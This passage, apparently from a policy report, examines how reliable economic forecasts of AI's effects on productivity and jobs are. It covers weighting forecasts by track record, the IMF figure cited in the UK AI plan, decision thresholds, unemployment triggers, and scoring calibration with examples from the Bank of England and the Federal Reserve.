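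Current data support this view. Xinhua reported that, according to the OECD's December outlook, fewer than 10% of people use AI every day and most companies that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it. Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026) reported that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, had found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data by April. The OECD was slightly more open to an effect, writing that recent productivity figures "may partly reflect emerging AI effects". Earlier predictions of sudden change also have a poor record, including the prediction that automation would soon replace truck drivers.

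In the late 1990s, the spread of information technology arguably added about 0.65 percentage points a year to US growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and equipment don't explain. Economists in the survey expected AI to add roughly half as much by 2030 and about as much by 2050.

### The case that past errors understate future ones

An issuer's past errors show how wrong it has been under past conditions. None of the IMF, OBR or BLS evaluations covers a period in which machines could do most office work, so they can't show how large the errors would be in such a period. Similarly, the OBR's inflation forecasts looked reliable until 2021 because earlier evaluations didn't cover conditions like those that followed.

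The survey allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The IMF's typical error of 1.8 points a year for a rich country implies an error of about 0.8 points in average growth over five years, if the yearly errors are unrelated. In the rapid scenario, the economists' range of 1.0% to 7.0% implies a typical error of about 2.3 points, and growth is about 1.2 points higher than in other futures. Combining the two with a 14% chance of rapid progress gives:

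average squared error = 0.86 × 0.8² + 0.14 × 2.3² + 0.86 × 0.14 × 1.2² ≈ 1.46

The square root is about 1.2 points, 50% larger than the error from the past record alone. This figure is rough because the calculation assumes bell curves and uses a range for the late 2040s. But it uses the economists' own probability of rapid progress, which they gave before most of the Remote Labor Index's rise. If that probability were 28%, the typical error would be about 1.5 points.

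The history of slow adoption may also be a poor guide to AI. Factories had to be rebuilt before electricity made them more productive, whereas a company can start using a better AI model the day it comes out. AI agents could do some of the reorganising that slowed down earlier technologies. But hospitals will still have the same legal duties with a better model, and cautious managers may still hesitate, so those delays may not shrink at all.

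Most companies have barely begun to change how they work, so the case for gradual change is much more convincing for forecasts of the next two or three years than for forecasts of 2035. If companies take five years to put new AI capabilities to use, nearly all of the effect would fall outside an outlook that ends in 2028, but five years of it would still fall within a ten-year projection that assumes the historical pace.

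## Setting the weight of a forecast in a policy decision

A minister may learn from these checks that an issuer's forecasts tend to be too high, or that they are barely more accurate than the past average, but still has to put one number in a budget. The best number is usually between the forecast and what the minister would have assumed without it.

### Turning a track record into a weight

In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a simple regression for comparing an issuer's past forecasts with what happened:

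outcome = a + b × forecast + error

If a is 0 and b is 1, readers can use the forecasts without adjusting them. If b is 0.4, actual growth was on average only 0.4 points higher for each extra point of growth the issuer forecast.

Policymakers can use the same idea in a more convenient form. They start from a base rate, which is the number they would use if the forecast didn't exist, such as average past growth:

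estimate = base rate + weight × (forecast − base rate)

The weight corresponds to b, and the two formulas give the same estimate when a equals (1 − b) × base rate. Suppose the base rate is 1%, the forecast is 2.5%, and the weight is 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration. The forecast is 1.5 percentage points above the base rate, so the estimate rises from the base rate by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points, to 1.6%.

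The weight comes from past forecasts. The next table has five invented years, with all gaps in percentage points.

| Year | Forecast minus base rate | Outcome minus base rate | Product of the two gaps | Forecast gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.50 | 1.00 |
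| Sum | | | 2.60 | 6.50 |

The best weight is the first sum divided by the second, or 2.6 ÷ 6.5 = 0.4. Over these five years, the base rate alone had an RMSE of 0.6 points, the forecast alone 0.8, and the weighted estimate 0.4. So a forecast that is less accurate than the base rate can still improve the estimate if it is given only partial weight. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the weight was calculated from the same five years. In practice, an analyst would need dozens of forecasts and should test the weight on later ones.

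The same arithmetic gives a rough weight for IMF forecasts. A forecast beats the base rate, here the past average, only if its best weight is above 0.5. Celasun and colleagues found that the past average beat the IMF in about half of advanced economies at one year ahead, and in close to half of all countries at three to five years ahead. The typical weight at those horizons is therefore probably close to 0.5. It should be much higher for October forecasts of the current year, which the past average rarely beat.

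Policymakers should correct a forecast for bias before deciding how much weight to give it. Celasun and colleagues found a statistically clear upward bias in forecasts three to five years ahead for just over a quarter of countries. Among poorer countries, the bias tended to be worse in the smaller economies. Subtracting half a point from every long-range forecast is reasonable for a country with a short record, but for a country with a long record, the correction should be based on the average error of its own past forecasts.

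If the forecast has a weight of 0.4, the base rate has a weight of 0.6, so a base rate that is one point too high makes the estimate 0.6 points too high. Choosing a base rate is difficult for UK productivity, which grew much faster before the financial crisis than after it. In November 2017 the OBR lowered its forecast of productivity growth in the final year by 0.6 points, its largest single cut. According to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, the OBR had decided to put more weight on trends since the crisis, which amounts to changing its base rate. Figures for recent years can also change. In October 2026 the OBR wrote that revisions by the national statistics office had left recent productivity growth "highly uncertain".

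### Adding an error band

The planner also needs to know how far off the weighted estimate could be. The OBR bases its ranges on its past errors. For 2027 it forecasts UK growth of 1%, with a one-in-five chance of growth above 2¼% and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. It says these ranges assume that future errors will resemble past ones and don't account for how uncertain conditions are now.

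Suppose the imaginary country's 1.6% estimate is for average growth over five years. The IMF's typical error for a rich country over that period was about 0.8 points, and an 80% range extends 1.28 typical errors on either side of the estimate, so the range is 0.6% to 2.6%. In the earlier calculation, a 14% chance of rapid AI progress raised the typical error to about 1.2 points, which widens the range to about 0.1% to 3.1%. The top of the range should probably rise by more than the bottom falls, because economists expected rapid progress to raise growth on balance.

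Both ranges include the base rate of 1%. A government that plans for 1.6% should therefore also check that its plans would still work at 1%, and probably at zero.

### When nobody has scored the forecast

Most forecasts of AI's effects have no track record to put into the regression, so the next best evidence is the issuer's record on similar forecasts. Employers in the World Economic Forum's 2018 survey expected machines' share of working hours to rise by 13 percentage points, but the reported share rose by about 5 points. With no change as the base rate, this implies a weight of 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.4. That weight comes from a single case with a changing sample, but it is a better starting point than full trust.

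The weight can also be above 1. A reader who thinks that an agency habitually projects too little change should move further from the base rate than the agency did. The number of photographic process workers, for example, fell by nearly three times as much as the BLS had projected, although one example can't establish a habit.

If there isn't even a record of similar forecasts, it is better to work out the best choice at several weights, such as 0, 0.4 and 1, than to argue about the right weight. If the best choice is the same each time, the weight doesn't matter. If it changes, the decision depends on an untested forecast, and the analyst should look for a cheaper or more reversible version of the policy.

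An exposure estimate should get no weight as a forecast of job losses because it doesn't predict how many jobs will be lost. It can still help a ministry decide which occupations to watch. Several forecasts built on the same database should get little more weight than one, since the others add little independent evidence.

### The IMF estimate behind the UK's AI plan

In January 2025, the UK government adopted a plan with 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. In the press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), officials cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if the country fully embraced it, and added that the gains could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade.

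Clifford wrote in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. He cited a report on Google's impact by the consultancy Public First, and the plan doesn't include the IMF figure. If the £400 billion means annual output, it is about 13% of UK GDP, and adding that much in roughly five years would require faster growth than even the IMF's highest scenario.

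When the UK government commissioned the plan in July 2024, it used the same IMF number but warned that the impact depended on AI's wider development and adoption, and that "realisation could be gradual". Ministers gave Parliament the same warning. By January 2025, the only remaining condition was that AI be fully embraced.

#### What the IMF had estimated

The number comes from a short box by Marina Tavares (2024) in the IMF's April 2024 *World Economic Outlook*. Tavares also helped produce the 40% exposure estimate, and the box builds on the same exposure index. It compares two scenarios in a model of the economy of the UK, chosen partly because it is highly exposed to AI.

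In the first scenario, AI greatly helps people in jobs where it complements human work, and output rises by almost 10%. In the second, AI also raises productivity across the economy, and output rises by 16%. Most of the gain arrives in the first decade. Spread evenly over ten years, the smaller gain is about 0.9% a year and the larger is 1.5%, which is probably where the published range comes from.

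Much of the gain comes from companies investing in more equipment and software. Total factor productivity rises by almost 4% in the second scenario, or about 0.4% a year. Tavares linked the UK's large gains to its digital infrastructure, skilled workers, innovation and regulation. The box gives no probability for either scenario, so the 1.5 is the top of a range of projections, not a forecast.

Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) presented the IMF's estimate as a forecast, reporting that the IMF "predicted" that AI would increase UK productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year.

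The IMF's actual forecast for the UK was far more modest. Four months after the press release, its staff put medium-term potential growth at 1.4% a year from all sources (*United Kingdom*, 2025). If AI were contributing 1.5 points of that, growth from all other sources combined would have to be negative.

#### The money figure

The £47 billion has a different problem, in that it appears to be the value of a single year's extra growth. In 2025–26 the UK paid £109 billion in debt interest, or 3.5% of GDP (OBR), which implies a GDP of about £3.1 trillion, and 1.5% of that is £47 billion.

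Extra growth accumulates, because the second year's gain comes on top of the first. An economy that grew 1.5 percentage points faster for ten years would end up about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the average gain over the decade would be roughly five times £47 billion. The press release therefore gave readers too little reason to doubt the growth rate, and its total was much too small if that rate was right.

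#### Later estimates

In November 2025, the OBR estimated that AI could raise UK productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years. It called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it to come in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

IMF staff returned to the question in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), which cited IMF research that put the UK's total factor productivity gains at 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The paper's own model gave a gain of 1.4% over ten years, with output about 3% higher after five years and 8% after ten.

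| Published | Quantity | AI's addition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (Tavares) | Output in the long run, mostly within ten years | Almost 10% or 16% |
| April 2024 (Tavares) | Total factor productivity, higher scenario | Almost 4%, or about 0.4% a year |
| November 2025 (OBR) | Productivity growth within ten years | Up to 0.8 points a year |
| July 2026 (Bellon and colleagues) | Output after ten years | About 8%, or 0.8% a year |
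| July 2026 (Bellon and colleagues) | Total factor productivity after ten years | 1.4%, or about 0.1% a year |

On the closest comparison, the IMF's estimate of the annual gain in output fell from between 0.9% and 1.5% to about 0.8%. The later range of 0.1 to 0.5 is for total factor productivity, so comparing it with the 1.5% for output would wrongly suggest that the IMF had cut its estimate by two-thirds or more.

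Bellon and colleagues' estimate also assumes that the UK fixes its slow planning system, high energy costs and shortage of finance for growing companies, and that AI keeps getting much cheaper. They estimated that halving regulatory constraints and the wage premium for AI specialists could together raise the output gains by two-thirds, to about 13%. They asked readers to treat the scenarios as illustrations of what policies could do, "rather than as a forecast". A government that cites such an estimate as a reason for optimism without making the reforms is ignoring the conditions it depends on.

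#### Applying the weight

Without a better estimate, the base rate for AI's extra contribution to UK growth is zero. Treating the 1.5-point scenario as a forecast and giving it a weight of 0.4 would have added 0.6 percentage points a year. That would have been too much, because 1.5 points is the most optimistic scenario and the model has no track record of forecasting ten years ahead. Giving the middle of the range, 1.2 points, a weight of 0.2 would have added about a quarter of a point. Giving the 2026 estimate of 0.8 points a weight of 0.4 adds about 0.3 points.

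A planning figure of 0.2 to 0.3 points a year over the decade seems reasonable, with less before 2030 if the OBR is right about the timing. The true figure could easily be zero or above one.

The chancellor has reason to budget for less than this best estimate. In October 2026, the OBR left its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity growth unchanged and mentioned AI as something that might push growth above it. It estimated that if productivity growth were half a point lower than forecast, annual borrowing could be £40 billion higher. A shortfall of a quarter of a point might therefore add about £20 billion to borrowing. The chancellor's margin for meeting the main budget rule was £15 billion. These figures are for different years and slightly different measures of borrowing, but they suggest that a government could break its rule if it spent the revenue it expected from a modest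 AI boom and the boom didn't arrive.

### When a changed forecast should change the decision

A reversal in a forecast need not reverse the policy based on it. Suppose a retraining programme costs 1 and would avert a loss of 5 if many clerical jobs disappeared. The programme is worth running if:

probability of the loss > cost ÷ loss averted = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

If the forecast probability falls from 60% to 30%, the programme is still worth running, because on average it averts a loss of 1.5 for every 1 spent. A much smaller fall, from 22% to 18%, would change the decision because it crosses the break-even threshold of 20%. A minister who knows the threshold can ignore most revisions, since they don't cross it.

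The minister should apply this cost-loss rule to the probability they believe, which may not be the published one. If the minister's base rate is 10% and the forecaster's record justifies a weight of 0.4, the published 60% becomes 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 30%, and the published 30% becomes 18%. The revision now crosses the threshold, so the minister has to weight the forecast before applying the rule.

The threshold also depends on how well the programme works. If retraining would avert only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 40%. Evaluations of earlier retraining schemes could then matter more to the decision than another forecast of job losses. If the size of a programme can vary, each part has its own threshold. The first thousand places might be worth funding at a 10% probability because they would go to the people most likely to lose their jobs, while the last thousand might need 50%.

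### Commitments that are hard to undo

The rule assumes that a government must act now or not at all. If the government can wait and learn more, a project with a net benefit on average may still be the wrong choice today.

A hypothetical data centre costs 10 to build. It will be worth 24 if demand for AI is high and 4 if demand is low, and the two are equally likely. Building now gives an average gain of 14 − 10 = 4. If the government waits two years to find out the demand, it builds only if demand is high. The delay reduces the benefits by 2, so the gain is 24 − 10 − 2 = 12 half of the time and zero otherwise, an average of 6. Waiting is better, even though building now would be profitable on average.

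The result depends on the loss from delay. If waiting caused a loss of 8 when demand was high, because other countries had meanwhile attracted the companies, the average gain from waiting would fall to 3 and the government should build now. The two options have the same average gain when this loss is 6.

Clifford supported the UK plan because he thought delay would be harmful. He called it an "asymmetric bet", arguing that investing too little carried much greater risks than investing too much. If AI progress slowed, the country would still benefit from using existing AI and from better infrastructure. If progress continued, a country without its own AI industry would have little say in what followed. This argument would have held even if the IMF's growth forecast had been much lower, because it rests on the harm from delay. That harm has to be shown with other evidence, since a growth forecast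 doesn't measure it.

The recommendations in the UK's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) differ widely in how easily a government could undo them. In its official response, the government committed to increasing public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and drawing up a ten-year roadmap. It also agreed to test AI tools in public services in small pilots and expand only the successful ones. A wrong forecast would do little harm in a pilot that officials can stop after six months.

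Splitting a large commitment into stages gives some of the same protection. In its response, the government planned for the first "AI Growth Zone", an area with easier planning approval and better access to power, to open with 100 megawatts of data centre capacity and grow to 500. The government can decide on the other 400 when it knows more. For computing hardware, falling prices are another reason to buy in stages. Clifford's plan assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing power. At those prices, twenty times the original capacity would cost about two and a half times as much.

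### Acting early, waiting for harm, or setting triggers

People who agree about all of the numbers may still disagree about how long a government should wait for evidence.

Advocates of early action would base policy on severe scenarios, even unlikely ones, because the losses would be large and preparation takes years. Clifford made this argument about losing a domestic AI industry. For jobs, this would mean creating a broad safety net before many people need it. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the general public supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income as well as retraining, while experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The best objection is that anyone can describe a severe scenario, and without probabilities a government cannot decide which ones deserve money. A government that acted on all of them would have cut training for truck drivers a decade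 ago and might have had a shortage of drivers.

Others would wait for observed harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with most problems if they appear. This avoids spending money on harms that never occur, and the many failed predictions of mass unemployment support it. Its weakness is that help can arrive too late. Employment of US customer service representatives fell in a single year by almost as much as the BLS had projected for ten. A college that waited until the decline was certain to start planning new courses would have had nothing to offer the first people to lose their jobs.

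A trigger is a compromise between the two. The legislature decides in advance what will happen if a published statistic crosses a threshold, so it doesn't have to trust a forecast today or start a debate during a crisis.

The United States already has such a law for ordinary recessions. Its extended benefits programme gives unemployed people up to 13 more weeks of payments when their state's insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year.

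Neither would work well for AI. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected unemployment of only about 6% even with rapid AI progress, because many people would leave the labour force. If unemployment climbed evenly from 4.5% to 6% over five years, it would rise by 0.3 points a year, and Sahm's trigger would never fire. The employment rate of people in a fixed age range would be a better statistic, because it falls when people stop looking for work and is less affected by an ageing population.

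The strongest objection to triggers is that the legislature has to choose the right statistic before it knows what the harm will look like. The legislature could also repeal an expensive trigger just before it activates. Still, the cost-loss rule suggests that cheap and reversible measures, such as expanding courses that are useful anyway, don't need to wait, and that triggers suit expensive payments that a government could start within months. Neither approach helps much with power stations or universities, which take years to build, so the government has to rely on forecasts and build them in stages.

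### A bill to count AI-related job changes

A trigger specific to AI would need data on which job changes AI has caused, and no statistical agency collects that data. To fill this gap, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job changes to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results.

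The bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require quarterly reports on layoffs, new hires and positions left open because AI had taken over the tasks, according to Fox News. Some privately held companies might also have to report. Warner said in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that "good policy starts with good data". The bill would not trigger any payments or taxes automatically, but it would supply data for such a trigger.

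The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker WTFVote still listed that as the latest action in mid-2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

By April 2026, Warner had also asked the Department of Labor, the BLS and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on AI and work (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The agencies could do some of this without a new law. He had also introduced bills to set up a commission on AI's economic effects and to encourage employers to pay for training.

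Company reports would have a weakness because the company decides whether AI caused a layoff. Suppose an insurer introduces an AI system, loses customers and cuts 200 staff in the same quarter. It could honestly report anything from 0 to 200 AI-related layoffs, depending on how its executives want the company to look. If the reports triggered a tax on automation, most companies would have a strong reason to report as few as possible. Companies would probably report more honestly if their reports had no consequences, so the data are better suited to research than to triggering a tax.

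Total employment by occupation is harder to manipulate. A trigger based on it can also work without proof that AI caused the job losses, because someone who loses a clerical job needs much the same help whether the cause was AI or a merger.

### Testing a trigger against late and revised data

Companies would have 30 days after each quarter ends to report, according to Briefly's *Hawley and Warner Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring AI Job Impact Reporting*. A report of a layoff on 1 January could reach the Department of Labor as late as 30 April, and the department would then have to compile the results. If the trigger required two bad quarters in a row, the second set of reports would arrive around 30 July, seven months after the first layoffs.

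Requiring a second quarter helps because survey data contain random errors. Suppose a trigger fires when measured employment in a group of occupations is at least 3% below its trend, and the typical measurement error is 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the chance that the trigger fires, assuming errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated from one quarter to the next.

| True fall below trend | One quarter is enough | Two quarters in a row |
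|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 91% | 83% |

The government would check forty times in ten years, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time. If employment never left its trend, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%. Requiring two quarters cuts that to about 2%, but it adds a three-month delay and makes missing a moderate fall more likely.

In practice, however, errors in consecutive quarters are often related. Payroll data are corrected only once a year, so an error can last several quarters, and a second bad quarter may repeat the mistake in the first. Checking a second source is therefore a better safeguard than waiting for a second bad quarter. The law could use the monthly survey to start payments and the tax records, which arrive later but are more complete, to determine whether they continue.

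Revisions also do less damage if payments rise gradually with the size of the fall. With a single threshold at 3%, a correction from 3.1% to 2.9% would cancel the whole programme. If funding instead rose evenly from zero at a fall of 2% to its full level at 6%, the same correction would reduce it from 27.5% to 22.5% of the full amount.

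## What institutions would have to publish for their forecasts to be calibrated

A minister applying the cost-loss rule needs a probability and some reason to believe it. If an institution's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply, the minister can use those probabilities without adjustment. The World Economic Forum, the IMF and the BLS attach no probabilities to their headline numbers on AI and jobs, so nobody can check whether those numbers are calibrated.

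### Writing a forecast that can be checked

Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2025 report expected AI and information processing to displace about 9 million jobs by 2030. This forecast can't be checked, because no agency counts the jobs that AI displaces. The table below gives a checkable version for one occupation, with invented probabilities.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The number of customer service representatives in the United States |
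| Date | 2030 |
| Data source | The first count for 2030 that the BLS publishes with its employment projections |
| Range | An 80% chance of between 2.1 and 2.6 million (the count for 2025 was 2.67 million) |
| Probability | A 40% chance of fewer than 2.3 million |
| Conditions | 60% if an AI agent scores above 80% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028, and 30% if none does |
| Archive | A dated copy, held by another organisation, that the issuer can't alter |

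The new headline would be that there is a 40% chance of customer service jobs falling below 2.3 million by 2030. This is less striking than 9 million lost jobs, but anyone could check the outcome in 2031.

The three probabilities are consistent only if the issuer gives the condition a one-in-three chance, since ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 30% = 40%. The issuer should publish that one-in-three probability too, because it is a forecast of AI progress that can be checked two years earlier. The gap between 60% and 30% shows how strongly the issuer links these jobs to AI. Only one of those two probabilities can be scored, because the condition either happens or doesn't.

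The exact data source matters because agencies revise their figures. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared most forecasts with figures published three years after the event. The Bank's growth and labour market forecasts looked better against the first published figures. An issuer that could choose between the two afterwards would be tempted to use whichever made its forecasts look more accurate.

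Institutions also have to keep old forecasts available. The IMF has published *World Economic Outlook* forecasts since 1980, but when its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed them in 2014, the IMF's website had none from before the late 1990s.

The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues comes closest to this design. It reports forecasts of specific statistics for 2030 and 2050, with 80% ranges. The scenarios are its weak point, because someone will have to judge which of three long descriptions best matches AI in 2030.

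### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If customer service jobs fall below 2.3 million, the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If they don't, it scores 0.4² = 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

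Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by publishing the probability they believe. Suppose an economist believes an event has a 70% chance. Publishing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Publishing 90% to look decisive gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart, which a forecaster can fail to do and still be calibrated. If half of 100 occupations will shrink, a forecaster who gives every occupation a 50% chance of shrinking is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives 80% to fifty of them, of which 40 shrink, and 20% to the other fifty, of which 10 shrink. But the second forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 and the first's is 0.25 (lower is better), and only the second forecaster can help a minister decide whom to retrain.

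For ranges, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. Twenty 80% ranges should contain about 16 outcomes. An issuer could cheat by publishing four absurdly wide ranges for every absurdly narrow one, so statisticians also use a score that penalises width:

score for an 80% range = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome missed the range

If the outcome is 2.7 million jobs, the range of 2.1 to 2.6 million scores 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.5, while a range of 1.9 to 2.8 million would get a better score of 0.9. But whenever the narrower range contains the outcome, the wider range's score of 0.9 is worse than the narrower range's 0.5.

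### How many forecasts it takes

An issuer whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time is badly overconfident, but a handful of forecasts won't reveal it. Suppose an analyst wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated issuer only 5% of the time and catches the overconfident one 80% of the time. The number of independent forecasts needed is about:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

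The values 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The analyst would collect 29 forecasts and call the issuer overconfident if 19 or fewer outcomes fell inside the ranges.

An institution that publishes one headline forecast every two years would take nearly sixty years to produce 29, and the last couldn't be scored until the period it covers had ended. After five forecasts, or about a decade, a test with the same limit on false accusations would catch the overconfident issuer only 9% of the time. Even 29 forecasts may be too few if each covers five years, because the periods overlap and a single pandemic could throw off two or three forecasts.

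Shorter horizons and more outcomes speed this up. The BLS already scores 820 detailed occupations at once. If it gave each one an 80% range for the following year, a single edition would seem to provide far more than 29 tests. But a recession would push many occupations below their ranges together. The formula for the effective number of forecasts applies here too, with r as the correlation between misses:

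820 ÷ (1 + 819 × 0.1) ≈ 10

If the correlation between occupations is 0.1, the 820 occupations count as about ten independent forecasts, so three annual editions would be enough for the test. If it is 0.3, they count as only about three, and the test would take nine years. Forecasts for many countries have the same problem, since a global recession hits most countries.

An institution can lower the correlation between its forecast errors for different occupations by forecasting each occupation's share of employment instead of its number of jobs. A recession that cut every occupation by 5% would leave the shares unchanged.

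### How confident forecasters are, and how confident they should be

Good calibration one year ahead doesn't guarantee good calibration five years ahead. The best evidence comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that the forecasters' stated uncertainty matched their errors for horizons of up to a year, but not beyond. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* reported errors two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty, but at horizons of two to four quarters, so the two accounts differ on where the overconfidence begins.

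Don Moore and Sandy Campbell, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the same survey and found that forecasters were on average 53% confident of being right but were right only 23% of the time. Psychologists call this excessive certainty in one's own answer overprecision. If the IMF or the World Economic Forum simply asked its experts for probabilities, the resulting ranges would therefore probably be too narrow, especially for 2030 and beyond.

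The US Federal Reserve avoids the problem by calculating its ranges from past errors. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method. Staff take the previous twenty years of forecasts from six sources, including the Fed itself, the Congressional Budget Office and private economists. They average the sources' root mean squared errors at each forecast horizon and set the range at the policymakers' median forecast plus or minus that average. If errors follow a bell curve, about 70% of outcomes should fall inside the range.

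The ranges are wide. At the longest horizons, the RMSE is about 2 percentage points, so a forecast of 5% unemployment comes with a range of 3% to 7%.

Reifschneider and Tulip checked the policymakers' forecasts from late 2007 to 2015. The ranges contained 72% of outcomes for growth, 75% for inflation and 78% for unemployment. These results look this good partly because the ranges were calculated from errors in 1996–2015, which include the years being tested. Errors in 1988–2007 were smaller, especially for growth and unemployment, so ranges that the Fed could have published in 2007 would have been narrower and contained fewer outcomes.

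Using six sources also adds less evidence than it seems to, because their errors were highly correlated, typically at 0.85 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, six sources provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. The main benefit of using six is a longer record, because for many years the Fed's policymakers forecast no more than eighteen months ahead.

For total employment in each occupation, the BLS could publish the range that would have contained 80% of its past errors. Nobody can calculate such a range for AI's effect on jobs, because there are no past errors to use.

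### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England has published probabilities for its forecasts since the mid-1990s, in "fan charts" whose shaded bands widen as the forecast becomes more uncertain. In July 2023, after UK inflation had peaked at 11.1%, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that the Bank's accuracy had fallen sharply, but no more than that of other central banks and UK forecasters.

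The worst problems Bernanke found were outdated software and neglected models. Staff usually built a new forecast by making small changes to the previous one. Bernanke warned that this could make them slow to notice that the economy had changed, which is a plausible cause of the smoothing that Nordhaus's test is meant to detect.

Bernanke also recommended abolishing the fan charts. Staff based the charts' bands on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020, and the policy committee then widened or tilted the bands by judgement. Bernanke saw little or no data behind these adjustments and thought they gave "a false sense of precision". He proposed that the Bank instead publish its record of forecast errors, a written description of the risks, and alternative scenarios.

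The forecasts also depended on assumptions that the committee didn't always believe. In August 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession, partly because its rules required it to assume that the government would do nothing about soaring household energy bills. Almost everyone expected the government to help. A result like this is a projection, and scoring it as a forecast would blame the Bank's economists for an assumption they had to make.

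Bernanke proposed rerunning old forecasts after replacing the assumed values with the actual ones, so that any remaining error would be due to the model or to judgement. The Bank's staff have since done this for the inflation peak, which was more than 8 percentage points above their forecasts from mid-2021. Higher energy prices explained about half of the miss. Because the issuer has an interest in blaming the assumptions, outsiders need to be able to verify such a calculation, and for that they need access to the model.

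#### What the Bank has changed

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve recommendations. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explained in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the main projection is now one that a majority of the committee considers "a reasonable baseline", rather than the committee's best collective judgement, as before. The Bank kept the fan charts "for now", but calculates them only from past errors and describes the balance of risks in words.

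In November 2025 the Bank of England's governor presented the new format, which includes detailed scenarios and a paragraph on each committee member's views (Bailey, 2025, in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). That month's *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2025) came with a spreadsheet of the main projection and the scenarios.

The Bank published its first new evaluation in January 2026, along with the data, the code and a technical paper, *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026). The staff concluded that none of the alternatives they tested would have outperformed the Bank over the previous decade. This is slightly generous, because a simple model using only past unemployment predicted unemployment one year ahead with errors about a fifth smaller than the Bank's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), an outside evaluation by Laura Coroneo, also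 found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained accurate compared with common benchmarks.

The staff scored the Bank's single most likely values, which shows how accurate those values were but not whether the ranges around them were calibrated. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), researchers from the Bank and several universities, tested the ranges in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*. They found the fan charts relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for growth.

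Abolishing the charts would have made such tests impossible for future forecasts, because nobody can score a statement that risks are "tilted upwards" or a scenario without a probability. Bernanke was right that the committee's adjustments needed evidence, but ranges calculated from past errors solve that problem and can still be scored.

### Who publishes what

The table compares the main issuers. "Ranges" means ranges with a stated probability around the main forecast.

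| Issuer | Old forecasts | Ranges | Scores itself | Evaluated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Past reports online | No | Not its headline | Nobody can score the headline |
| BLS | Available | No | Yes | Atalay |
| IMF | Hard to find before 1998 | Mostly scenarios | Staff studies | Its independent office and commissioned academics |
| OBR | Available | Yes, from past errors | Yes | Castle and colleagues |
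| Congressional Budget Office | Available | Yes | Yes | Reifschneider and Tulip |
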